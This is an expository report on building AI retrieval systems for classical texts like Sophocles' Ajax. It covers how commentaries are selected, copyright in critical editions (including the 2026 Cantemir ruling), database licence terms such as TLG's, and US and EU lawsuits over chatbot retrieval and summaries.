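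Quotas for each school of scholarship would protect minority views, provided someone could assign commentators to schools. For *Ajax*, language is the easiest label to apply, and a collection limited to English would lose most of the tradition. But language is a poor guide to a commentator's ideas. Lobeck was a German scholar who wrote his 1835 commentary in Latin. Jebb and Campbell both worked in Victorian Britain and may share assumptions.

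The last rule is to let an editorial board choose. Editors at Dickinson College Commentaries, a free website for readers of Latin and Greek, already work this way. They select notes from several earlier commentaries, most of them in the public domain, edit the notes for clarity and name the source after each one. A board can choose line by line, taking Jebb where his explanation of the Greek is still the clearest and a later scholar where the evidence has changed. The other three rules can't do this because they rank whole books or articles.

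A board favours what its members know and value, which may be the readings that already dominate scholarship, so the members should sign their choices, as editors of printed commentaries do. Labour is the larger obstacle, since a board that spent ten minutes on each of the 1,420 lines of *Ajax* would need about 237 hours for that play alone.

The builder can save much of that time by using different rules for different questions. For the text, the system should use the most recent critical edition the builder may lawfully include, with its apparatus. When commentators disagree because one had evidence the other lacked, as on line 699, the answer should give the later evidence more weight and explain why. When they had the same evidence but judged it differently, the answer should report both views with names and dates.

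The board could then concentrate on the disputed lines. Even with a free collection, it could start by listing the places where papyri or newly studied manuscripts have changed the evidence since 1896, and add a short warning to Jebb's note on each.

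## Who owns a critical text, and what subscriptions forbid

To explain line 699 of *Ajax* properly, a system needs an edition recent enough to take account of the papyrus. Nobody owns Sophocles' play, but an editor or publisher may own much of the rest of the book. The law treats the parts of a critical edition differently, and countries disagree about the most important part, the edited text. Subscription terms can also forbid readers to copy words that copyright doesn't protect.

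### The layers of an edition

| Layer | In an edition of *Ajax* | Does copyright cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ancient work | What Sophocles wrote | No |
| Established text | The editor's choice of "Mysian" or "Nysian" | Disputed |
| Apparatus | The list of which copies have which word | Probably not a single entry, but possibly the selection and arrangement |
| Notes | The editor's reasons for the choice | Yes |
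| Translation | An English version printed beside the Greek | Yes |

In the EU, copyright in notes and translations lasts for the author's life plus seventy years. Jebb died in 1905, so his are out of copyright. A builder who wants to use a living scholar's commentary will need permission for at least another seventy years.

Copyright covers wording but not ideas. Anyone may report that a commentator prefers "Mysian" and explain the reasons in their own words. This is useful to an editorial board that writes its own summaries of a dispute, but less useful to a retrieval system, which normally works with the commentator's sentences.

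The established text is the hardest layer to classify. An editor who succeeded completely would print exactly what Sophocles wrote and add no words of their own. Yet two editors of the same play rarely print identical texts, so each has made editorial choices.

### The Cantemir case

On 19 March 2026, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on whether copyright can protect a critical edition. The case concerned a Latin history of the Ottoman court that Prince Dimitrie Cantemir wrote in the early eighteenth century. The Romanian classicist Dan Slușanschi edited it from a manuscript at Harvard, correcting words, supplying missing ones and explaining his decisions in notes. His edition came out in 2001.

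Slușanschi died in 2013, and two years later a Romanian foundation published the history in Latin and Romanian. According to *Originality in Thin Spaces* (Diaconiță, 2026), the Romanian courts found that this book reproduced Slușanschi's whole edition. It also included corrections he had not published and named him only in footnotes.

His heirs sued and won in two courts. In the final appeal, the foundation and the institute that had supplied it with his work argued that an editor of Latin has no creative freedom, because Latin has precise rules of syntax and the editor's only aim is to find the wording closest to what the author intended.

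The Court held that a critical edition can qualify for copyright if it reflects the editor's personality through free and creative choices. Those choices may concern the wording, the arrangement of text and notes, or the notes themselves. An edition doesn't qualify if technical rules left the editor no creative freedom, and the Court asked the Romanian judges to decide whether that was true of Slușanschi's edition.

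Lawyers already disagree about the wording. Diaconiță thinks that an editor who picks one of several plausible readings makes, in principle, a creative choice, even when expertise guides it. A commentator on The IPKat, an intellectual property blog, regards reconstruction as technical work and compares it to the military reports that the Court has given as an example of unprotected writing. The law firm Lewis Silkin, in *A critical decision* (2026), considers copyright understandable for an edition with detailed notes but doubtful for a reconstruction with nothing added.

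The blog's view fits cases like Cicero's *iudicandi* well. An editor who prints that word instead of *disputandi* uses judgement, but both words come from manuscripts, and the editor prints the one they believe Cicero wrote. Diaconiță's view is stronger where the manuscript has a hole and the editor has to compose half a sentence to fill it.

An edition that qualifies receives full copyright, however little freedom the editor had. Cantemir's own words remain free of copyright, and another scholar may edit the same manuscript. If someone copies only part of an edition, Lewis Silkin expects a court to separate the editor's contribution from the old text. A retrieval system could hardly do that from the text alone. It would need the apparatus and notes to identify Slușanschi's words, and those are the parts most likely to be in copyright.

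### Shorter rights for editors

Some European countries give editors a separate right that doesn't depend on creativity. Article 5 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2006/116/EC* (2006) lets member states protect "critical and scientific publications" of works in the public domain for up to 30 years after first publication. The European Commission suggested that the Court examine Slușanschi's edition under Article 5. Dean Spielmann, the Advocate General who advised the Court on the Cantemir case, rejected this suggestion in *Opinion of Advocate General Spielmann delivered on 26 June 2025* (2025) because the right is optional and Romania never adopted it.

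Germany has such a right in section 70 of its Copyright Act. The edition must result from scholarly analysis and differ substantially from known editions. The right belongs to the editor and lasts 25 years after publication. The editor doesn't have to show any personal touch, so a careful reconstruction can qualify even if every decision followed from the evidence.

The choice of right makes a large difference to a builder. European terms run to the end of a calendar year. For an edition with the same dates as Slușanschi's, published in 2001 by an editor who died in 2013, the German right would expire at the end of 2026, the longest right that Article 5 allows at the end of 2031, and copyright at the end of 2083.

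This explains why the trade press is concerned that the ruling could undermine the law Europe already had for such editions, as Clarke-Williams (2026) reports in *EU court copyright ruling raises questions over critical works protection*. If most good editions qualify for copyright, the existing right, which expires within a generation, will matter only for the plainest ones.

The 30-year limit in Article 5 did not free older European editions, because it applies only to the special right, in countries that have one. An editor's notes also have ordinary copyright, and since March 2026 the text may have it too. Digital classicists have long hoped that Article 5 would help them, and in Stoa's *Pre-1975 European scholarship = fair game?*, a blogger asked whether the limit had freed these editions.

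Britain has another short right, covering the typographical arrangement of a published edition for 25 years. It requires no originality, but it prohibits only facsimile copying. For Finglass's *Ajax* of 2011, it would run until the end of 2036. Typing out the Greek would not infringe this right, but photographing the pages for a scanning program might.

### Decisions in France, Israel and the United States

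In France, the publisher Droz sued its competitor Classiques Garnier for putting medieval French texts from Droz's editions online. Garnier had left out the introductions, notes and apparatus, so the dispute concerned only the established texts. A Paris court rejected the copyright claim in 2014, and an appeal court upheld the decision in 2017. The judges accepted that the editing took learning and effort, but held that copyright requires a creative contribution, which Droz had not shown in the texts.

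The Israeli case concerned Elisha Qimron's reconstruction of one of the Dead Sea Scrolls. He had spent years assembling the Hebrew text from dozens of fragments, deciding how they fitted together and composing words for the gaps. In 1991, before Qimron had published the reconstruction, Hershel Shanks printed it in the United States without his permission and without naming him. Israel's Supreme Court ruled for Qimron in 2000. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Reconstructing the Author, Not Re-Privatising the Text*, the decision meant that copyright protected the reconstruction but not the ancient fragments.

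In the leading American case, *Feist v. Rural* (1991), the Supreme Court ruled that a company was free to copy telephone listings from a rival's white pages. The Court held that copyright requires an author to have created the work independently and with at least a little creativity. Hard work is not enough, and someone who discovers a fact does not become its author. Copyright can still protect the selection and arrangement of facts, but listing subscribers alphabetically was too obvious to qualify.

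Under *Feist*, a builder has a good argument for copying the bare text of an edition. An editor who prints "Mysian" claims to have discovered what Sophocles wrote, which is a historical fact if the editor is right. The American copyright scholar David Nimmer used similar reasoning to argue that Qimron's text should not have qualified for copyright. An editor could reply that hoping a guess at missing words is right doesn't make it a fact. *Feist* doesn't settle the question, because the case didn't involve an editor.

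The outcomes differ partly because the defendants copied different things. Garnier copied texts without their notes, Shanks copied a reconstruction whose gaps the editor had filled, and the Romanian foundation copied an entire edition. The French result might therefore survive the European ruling, although courts may now find it harder to treat scholarly judgement as the opposite of creativity.

The legal tests have also varied. In *Sawkins v Hyperion* (2005), an English court protected a musicologist's performing editions of baroque music by Lalande, to which he had made thousands of editorial changes. British courts at the time based copyright on skill and labour. They now apply the same test as the EU, so the law firm Lewis Silkin advises caution with older British decisions.

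A website that serves several countries has to consider the law in each of them. The EU Court eased this burden a little in July 2026, in a case about Anne Frank's writings. Under certain conditions, an organisation may put a work online in a member state where its copyright has expired, even if copyright continues in another, according to OPI's *CJEU*, a notice from Greece's copyright office. The case depended partly on whether blocking visitors by location is enough when some of them can get around the block.

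### What a subscriber agrees to

The Thesaurus Linguae Graecae (TLG), at the University of California, Irvine, aims to collect all surviving Greek literature from antiquity to the present. It would be the obvious place to start for someone building a retrieval system for Sophocles or Plato. But subscribers use it under a contract, and its *Site License Agreement* and *Frequently Asked Questions* severely restrict its use in such a system.

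| Activity | TLG's terms |
|---|---|
| Searching for words and phrases on the site | Allowed |
| Statistical analysis for scholarly research | Allowed |
| Copying a few lines for research or a class handout | Allowed |
| Downloading a complete work | Forbidden |
| Redistributing larger portions of the texts | Forbidden |
| Charging others for a service that uses the texts | Forbidden |
| Letting "robots, spiders, or intelligent agents" search the site | Forbidden |

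Neither document mentions AI by name. The licence's phrase "intelligent agents", on its ordinary meaning, covers an agent like SPIRE's, which chooses its own searches. But it is an old term for programs that act on a user's behalf, and the licence may well have been written with simple download scripts in mind. It is less clear whether a student may paste three lines of Plato into a chatbot, because the rule on short passages allows research use but does not specify where the passage may be sent.

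The licence also lets scholars make indices as tools for their own research. A set of embeddings might count as an index, but a builder can't easily make one without first copying the texts, which the licence forbids. TLG limits how many pages a user may open, and it may cut off a library's access after misuse, so one overeager student could cause a whole university to lose access.

These terms apply even to texts that are out of copyright. TLG's example of a citation is T. W. Allen's *Iliad*, which Oxford published in 1931. Allen died in 1950, so his copyright in Europe expired at the end of 2020, and anyone there may scan the printed book. A subscriber still may not download the same Greek from TLG. Thesaurus Linguae Graecae's *Terms of use* states that the project's materials are "NOT in the public domain". A court might doubt that claim for words typed from Allen's book, but the subscriber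 has agreed to the restriction either way.

European law overrides some of these promises. Under a 2019 directive, a contract can't stop a university or library from mining texts for scientific research if it has lawful access to them. That would help a team counting how often Plato uses a word. It does much less for a company whose chatbot shows passages to the public, and Californian law governs TLG's licence.

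TLG has reasons to be strict. It is a non-profit project that spent heavily to create the collection, and it charges individuals $140 a year to recover part of its costs. A chatbot that served its texts to everyone could remove the reason to subscribe. TLG also offers an abridged collection that anyone can search for free, and it may supply digital copies to scholars preparing new critical editions.

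Harvard University Press sells online access to the Loeb Classical Library, which prints a translation beside each Greek or Latin text. According to the University of Alberta Library's notice *Loeb Classical Library*, that university's readers may use the texts for individual, non-commercial study or research, but may not systematically download or keep substantial portions. The notice doesn't mention AI, but it is only a summary, so a builder would need to check the contract itself. In any case, a builder could not fill a collection by downloading the Loebs one after another.

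### An edition that reaches the web late

An editing project can be willing to share its work and still have little to offer a retrieval system. Capitularia, based in Cologne, has been editing the decrees of the Frankish kings from nearly 400 manuscripts since 2014. Capitularia's *From the Engine Room* (2026) explains that the project's editors prepare the critical text, apparatus, notes and translation for a printed series. The publisher, the Monumenta Germaniae Historica, puts the printed edition on its own website only after an embargo.

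Capitularia already shares research data under an open licence, so a builder can get some of the project's material before the critical text is finished. A general reader needs the finished text, because transcriptions show what each scribe wrote but not which reading the editors prefer or why.

Capitularia would also like to put the critical text and translation on its own website. The editors' software can export them, but sometimes loses information in the process. The project is therefore considering a language model, trained on 20 to 30 finished examples, that would convert the apparatus entries into TEI for an editor to check. Early experiments with images of printed pages look promising. The rules for this conversion are clear, so an editor can catch mistakes by comparing the result with the page.

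Capitularia also describes, only as a possibility, a RAG chatbot that could answer questions such as "Which capitularies regulate monastic property?" The project has no budget for preparing the data for AI systems, and its staff question whether they or the people who want to use the data should do that work. They suggest that several academy projects could share it. Until someone pays for it, builders will have permission to use the data under an open licence but won't have usable files.

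### Publishing the data without the texts

Pan and colleagues, who built SPIRE, faced the same problem when they wanted others to be able to repeat their experiments. They regard the source texts as copyrighted, so they instead released lists of the works and the network of people, works and concepts that a model had extracted from the texts. For the 406 published papers in their test, they released the titles, research questions, findings and cited evidence, but not the papers themselves. They also supplied scripts for rebuilding the restricted parts.

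This is a sensible compromise. The links are facts, such as that Cicero names Plato in a certain passage, and a researcher can study thousands of them without having the passages. But someone who wants to check one of SPIRE's essays needs the Latin, and a list of works doesn't reliably identify the exact text when the source never named its editions. Two teams could obtain legal copies of everything on the list and still have different words in the same sentence. Listing each work's editor and year as well as its title would reduce the problem.

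The legal caution may be greater than necessary for some of the Latin, since many of The Latin Library's texts come from books that are out of copyright. But so many editions are unidentified that Pan and colleagues would have had trouble proving which texts were safe to use.

### What builders may use freely

The Perseus Digital Library and Open Greek and Latin offer the largest legal alternative for the classics. Both release TEI files under Creative Commons licences that let anyone copy and adapt them, usually if they credit the source and share adapted versions on the same terms. These licences allowed Humanitext to build its collection on the files. Builders should still check each file, because Perseus Digital Library's *Copyrights & Warranty* lists texts used by agreement with copyright holders, including Oxford University Press and the publisher of the Loebs. Those agreements don't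 automatically extend to anyone who copies the files.

Most of these texts follow old printed editions. Storr's 1913 *Ajax*, for example, was a Loeb and is free, but the Hugh Lloyd-Jones Loeb that replaced it in 1994 is not. A specialist could add the papyrus reading of line 699 to Storr's text without using a modern edition. Doing this for every line would take far longer than copying Finglass's apparatus, but the specialist would be collecting facts rather than taking another scholar's selection of them.

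New editions with open licences, like those in the Library of Digital Latin Texts, avoid the problem because their editors have given permission in advance. There are still far too few of these editions to cover the canon.

An open collection can also set separate terms for different uses of AI. In *AI & Data Licensing*, Source Library welcomes assistants that read or quote a page of its digitised books at a user's request, and asks them to give the page number and a link. It also welcomes AI search engines that index its pages, but companies need a separate licence to train commercial models on the collection or mine it in bulk. These terms suit retrieval well because readers can follow the citation back to the page.

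Modern commentary is the largest gap. Perseus has many notes to Greek and Latin authors, mostly by scholars of Jebb's generation. Recent openly licensed notes tend to be for students and to cover selected passages, as do the Dickinson College Commentaries and Ingo Gildenhard's free 2011 commentary on Cicero's prosecution of Verres, which covers 34 sections of one speech. A builder who chose carefully could assemble a good free collection for a Latin course, but would need the copyright holder's permission to use Garvie's or Finglass's notes on *Ajax*.

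## Licences and lawsuits over AI retrieval

Whether a builder needs permission to use Finglass's notes on *Ajax* depends partly on what the system does with them. Many early lawsuits against AI companies concerned the copying of books for training. In June 2025, a federal judge in California held that Anthropic's training of Claude on books was fair use, the American defence that allows some copying without permission. The judge did not extend the defence to pirated copies Anthropic had kept in a permanent library. The authors who sued hadn't claimed that Claude's answers copied their books. A retrieval system consults the text for each question and may show the reader enough of it to substitute for the book.

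### What happens to one note

Suppose a modern commentary's 80-word note on line 699 explains why the editor prints "Mysian" and not "Nysian". A system with a closed corpus would use the note in four steps.

| Step | What the system does | What a court might ask |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting | Stores a scan or file of the commentary | Did the builder get the copy lawfully? |
| Indexing | Cuts out the note and makes an embedding of it | May the builder keep a copy for searching? |
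| Retrieving | Fetches the note and puts it in the model's prompt | Does a brief copy inside a computer need permission? |
| Answering | Quotes, paraphrases or summarises the note | Does the answer copy the commentator's expression or replace the note? |

The system has to store the note's text as well as its embedding so that it can pass the text to the model. Open web retrieval can avoid keeping a permanent copy by fetching the page when a user asks a question.

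The last step is awkward for commentary because notes are so short. A two-sentence summary of this note, unlike one of a long newspaper article, might include everything a student needs, so the publisher could argue that the answer replaces the note. The builder could reply that the work is the whole commentary, of which one note is a tiny part. But a system that answers questions about every line of *Ajax* will eventually give the public a version of every note.

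### What American courts have decided

The US Copyright Office released a pre-publication version of its report on generative AI training in May 2025. Jones Day's *U.S. Copyright Office Issues Guidance on Generative AI Training* (2025) notes that the Office expected no substantive changes in the final text. The report treats retrieval separately from training. According to Mondaq's *Copyright Office Stakes Out Position on Use of Works for AI Training*, the Office found that RAG may be prima facie infringement (infringement unless a defence applies) because the system copies content and adds it to the prompt. The Office thought fair use less likely when a system summarises the works it retrieves than when it links to them. The Office's view doesn't bind judges, though it may influence them.

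Fair use depends on the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market. In *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), the federal appeals court that covers New York let Google scan whole books for a search engine that showed only snippets. Google had switched snippets off for dictionaries, cookbooks and other books where a single snippet might be all a reader needed. Commentaries are similar, because people often consult them for one note at a time.

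The closest ruling to a case about commentary concerns headnotes, which are short summaries of points in a court's decision. Like modern commentary on an old text, they are editorial writing attached to a text that nobody owns. Ross Intelligence used headnotes from Westlaw, a legal database, to develop a competing search tool. Bloomberg Law's *AI Fair-Use Ruling Lays First Marker as OpenAI, Meta Cases Loom* reports that the trial judge rejected Ross's fair use defence in 2025. He found that Ross's purpose in using the headnotes was not new enough and that the copying would harm Westlaw commercially. Ross's tool didn't generate text, though, and the company appealed.

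Two suits in New York concern retrieval directly. In the first, Condé Nast and other publishers sued Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, over answers from its Command models. Cohere asked Judge Colleen McMahon to dismiss the claim about summaries, arguing that Command put "the abstracted facts into new and original sentences", as quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Reflections on Judge McMahon's denial of partial motion to dismiss* (2025). She refused on 13 November 2025. She found the publishers' claim about "substitutive summaries" plausible, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's *Advanced Local Media LLC v. Cohere Inc* (2025). At this stage a judge asks only whether the alleged facts could amount to infringement, so she didn't decide whether the summaries infringed.

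She didn't rule on the legality of retrieval either. According to News/Media Alliance's *Judge Denies Cohere Motion to Dismiss*, Cohere had not challenged the claims about crawling websites for RAG or about answers that reproduced articles in full, so those claims went forward. She also allowed trademark claims over articles that Command had invented and attributed to the publishers. The operator of a chatbot that invents a note and attributes it to a publisher's commentary might face a similar claim.

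The second suit is closer to the subject of canonical texts because the plaintiffs, Encyclopaedia Britannica and its dictionary publisher, Merriam-Webster, publish reference works. They sued Perplexity in September 2025. Sigmon and Hinish's *Britannica v. Perplexity* describes the dispute as being about the use of the publishers' online content to ground an "answer engine". Bloomberg Law's *Britannica, Merriam-Webster Sue Perplexity AI Over Scraping* (2025) reports that the publishers accuse Perplexity of "massive copying" and of taking visits that bring in subscription revenue. A dictionary entry is about as long as a note on *Ajax*, so this case may show how a court compares a short answer with a short original.

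Perplexity asked the judge to remove the claim about its answers, arguing that a user who extracts protected text with unusual prompts does the copying, not the company (Bloomberg Law, *Perplexity Asks Judge to Ax User Infringement Claim in AI Suit*, 2025). Britannica and Merriam-Webster reply that Perplexity is artificially separating the copying of sources from the writing of answers (MLex, *Britannica, Webster defend US copyright claims against Perplexity*, 2025). The court's schedule gives the parties until 15 March 2027 to gather evidence (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Encyclopaedia Britannica v. Perplexity AI*).

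A website's owner can ask crawlers to avoid certain pages by listing them in a file called robots.txt. Barry Sookman's *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling* (2025) reports that a New York judge, in a December 2025 ruling in a case against OpenAI, held that ignoring this file does not break the American ban on circumventing technical protection. The crawler's operator may still be liable for copying the pages.

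### Mining and retrieval in Europe

The EU's 2019 copyright directive has two exceptions for text and data mining. Article 3 lets research organisations and libraries mine works for scientific research. Article 4 lets anyone, including companies, mine works they have lawful access to, unless the rightsholder has opted out. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) quotes the directive's definition of mining as automated analysis that generates information such as "patterns, trends and correlations".

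Source Library, the collection of digitised historical books run by the Embassy of the Free Mind in Amsterdam, opts out by publishing a machine-readable file that reserves its rights, sending the header "TDM-Reservation: 1" with every page and listing rules for training crawlers in robots.txt. An American judge did not treat robots.txt as a technical barrier, but in Europe it can form part of a legal reservation of rights.

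Counting how often commentators on *Ajax* mention Dionysus fits the definition of text and data mining, but showing a student what one of them wrote about line 699 looks much less like a search for patterns. The EU's Court of Justice will probably address this difference in *Like Company v Google*, its first case on generative AI.

Like Company, which publishes Hungarian news websites, complains that Google's Gemini chatbot reused its articles without permission between June 2023 and May 2024. The main example was an article about a plan to put dolphins in an aquarium at Lake Balaton, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Chatbot streścił artykuł o delfinach. Spór o prawa wydawców przed TSUE*. Like Company argued that Gemini's summary was so thorough that people had no reason to visit its site.

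In his opinion of 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar considered training generally lawful under Article 4 if the company had lawful access and the rightsholder hadn't opted out. But he advised the Court not to rule on training, because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on these articles.

He took a different view of retrieval. According to Hannes Snellman's *AI And Copyright* (2026), he thought the mining exception does not cover Gemini's RAG process. Another exception, for temporary copies, might cover it if both the access and the eventual use were lawful. A company could not rely on this exception if it got around a paywall or an effective block on crawlers, or if the answer kept the article's form of expression so recognisably that the reader no longer needed the original.

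Szpunar reasoned that a paraphrase can still infringe the publishers' right, because language models rephrase text so easily that a ban on exact copying alone would give publishers little protection. But the right protects only the way an article presents the news, so a chatbot may report the facts. He thought Gemini's answer about the dolphins probably did not infringe, because it did not seem to keep the article's recognisable expression and Google appeared to have suitable safeguards. He left the final assessment to the Hungarian court.

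The Advocate General's answer to an argument like Perplexity's would be less favourable to companies. Society for Computers & Law's *Advocate General gives opinion on AI chatbots using online news articles* reports that he considers the provider responsible if infringement is part of its business model or if it hasn't taken credible measures to prevent it. A builder could therefore limit the length of quotations and compare each answer with the retrieved notes before showing it.

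None of this is settled law. The Court follows most of its advisers' opinions but doesn't have to (Landauro and Foo, 2026, *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach*). Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* listed the case as still under deliberation in late November, and Rzeczpospolita expects a judgment in 2027.

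### Applying the opinion to a commentary

The case concerns a special right for press publishers, which commentators on Sophocles don't have. To qualify, a publication must appear under a regularly updated title and inform the public about news or other topics. The directive expressly excludes academic journals. A living scholar's notes have ordinary copyright, which lasts far longer than the press right's two years. In 2009, the Court held that ordinary copyright can protect even an eleven-word extract if the words express the author's own creativity.

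Szpunar based his test for copying on the one the Court already uses in copyright cases, so much of his reasoning could apply to commentary. If the Court adopts his reasoning, a closed corpus may be in a weaker legal position than open web search. The exception for temporary copies covers only transient or incidental copies. A chatbot that reads a free web page for a few seconds might qualify, but a system that stores Finglass's notes for years would not. The builder could try to defend the stored copy as text and data mining, but given Szpunar's view of RAG, that would be risky for a public service. Builders who carefully select and store their sources would then need a licence more than those who rely on open web search.

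The legally safest answers would report the evidence and the commentator's reasons without following the commentator's wording too closely, but this can make them less accurate. If a commentator writes that a papyrus "perhaps tips the balance", a system that avoids those words might claim that the papyrus settles the question.

A short quotation would preserve the hedge. European law allows quotation from published works for purposes such as criticism, if the writer names the source and quotes no more than the purpose requires. An answer has a fair claim to this exception if it compares two commentators and quotes the few words where they disagree, but a poor one if it prints both notes in full and adds nothing.

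### What academic publishers have licensed

A licence would remove much of this uncertainty. In May 2024, Informa, which owns Taylor & Francis, announced that it had agreed to give Microsoft access to its academic content and data. Informa expected more than $10 million at first, with further payments until 2027. It described the access as non-exclusive and mentioned improving AI systems, limits on verbatim extracts and detailed citations. The last two terms concern what a model's users see, so the agreement was evidently not only about training. The announcement did not make clear whether a chatbot could fetch and cite a Taylor & Francis commentary on request.

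Some scholars complained that Taylor & Francis had not asked them or offered an opt-out. The publisher replied that authors would receive royalties under their contracts. Many academic contracts give the publisher broad rights, so an author who objects may have no legal way to refuse.

Cambridge University Press gave its authors more control in 2024 by asking them to opt in before it licensed their books for generative AI. This respects scholars' wishes but could leave gaps. If one editor in a series agreed and another refused, a system would have a modern commentary on one play and nothing recent on the next. Oxford University Press confirmed the same year that it was working with companies that develop language models, but did not specify which books they could use.

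A builder should ask a publisher for explicit permission to store the text, make embeddings, put passages in a prompt and show quotations to readers. A licence for "AI training" might include none of the last three. The builder also needs to know what happens when the licence ends, because a note is easy to delete from an index but harder to remove from a model trained on it.

### Source Library's prices

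Most such deals are private. Source Library publishes its prices, and it charges separately for retrieval and training.

| What the customer buys | Price |
|---|---|
| Unlimited retrieval through its server | $499 a month |
| The same, with an uptime commitment, support and notice of new or retranslated texts | $1,999 a month |
| A training licence for one book | At least $250 |
| A training licence for the whole collection | $200,000 a year |

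Source Library lets any AI system ground answers in its pages for free if it gives credit. Paid monthly plans provide faster, unrestricted delivery. The cheaper plan costs $5,988 a year, about 3% of the price of training on the whole collection. Customers must show a link to the source page in their product.

The licence that covers training also covers "embedding-index use". A team that wants to build its own searchable index, as Humanitext did, might therefore need the more expensive licence, even if it never trains a model. At $250 a book, 40 books would cost at least $10,000, and a team that needed more than 800 would pay less by licensing the whole collection for a year.

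A paid Source Library licence would not include critical editions. Source Library's *Terms & Licensing* (2026) describes its English translations as AI-generated "scholarly aids, not authoritative translations" and advises readers to check the original before citing them. Newer models redo some translations and human scholars revise some, so a builder should store the date and wording of each passage it cites in case the text changes. The licence also excludes the page images, which a reader would need to check a doubtful transcription. The holding libraries set their own terms for those images.

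Until 5 November 2026, Source Library offered its translations under a Creative Commons licence that allowed commercial use. New copies come under a non-commercial licence, but copies obtained earlier keep the old terms. A company that downloaded a translation in October may therefore have rights that a competitor who downloaded it in December lacks, so it should keep a record of the download date.

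### Who gets the better answer

Large companies can afford agreements like Informa's, and a university can subscribe to a tool that includes modern commentaries. A volunteer project with no budget will often have to use Jebb, who wrote before the papyrus was published. Either kind of tool could give a student a scholarly citation for line 699, but probably only the licensed one would mention "Mysian".

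Citations can also lead to pages that readers can't open. If an answer cites a note in Finglass and a student's school doesn't have the book, the student can't tell whether the note supports the claim. A system can help by quoting the decisive phrase and linking to any free evidence, such as an image of the papyrus. If the publisher agrees, the system could also show the full note to students whose library login gives them access.

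Publishers argue that someone has to pay for the work these answers depend on. In the European Publishers Council's *AI Cannot Build Its News Services at Journalism's Expense* (2026), the council's director, Angela Mills Wade, asks how publishers can enforce their rights when they can't find out how AI services use their articles. The council also wants publishers to be able to block chatbots without losing their place in search results. Bloomberg Law's *News Outlets' Perplexity AI Suits Strike at Existential Threat* (2026) reports that the New York Times made the threat to publishers' income central to its suit against Perplexity, and cited the company's slogan "skip the links".

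The argument applies to commentaries, though perhaps with less force. An editor may spend ten years on a book that sells a few hundred copies, so losing even a few sales could stop a publisher from commissioning the next one. But the buyers are often university libraries, which won't necessarily cancel an order because a chatbot can summarise a note. Universities also pay many of the scholars who write commentaries, and the royalties are usually small. A fee paid entirely to the publisher would do little for these scholars.

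Supporters of wider access worry that licensing would strengthen the companies that can already pay. *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* warns that a rash decision could push Europe towards a "licensing economy", in which multinationals sell AI as a service while questions about creators' consent and pay remain unresolved. Bonadio and Guadamuz (2026), in *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, argue that chatbot summaries fall outside the press publishers' right when they paraphrase content within very short extracts. Google funded their study, which is a reason to read the other side as well.

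For canonical texts, the strongest argument for access is public funding. A university or research council that has paid for an edition could require the editor to release the apparatus and a short summary of each disputed passage under an open licence, while the publisher kept selling the full commentary. Even the volunteer project could then tell its users that line 699 has two readings and which copies support each.
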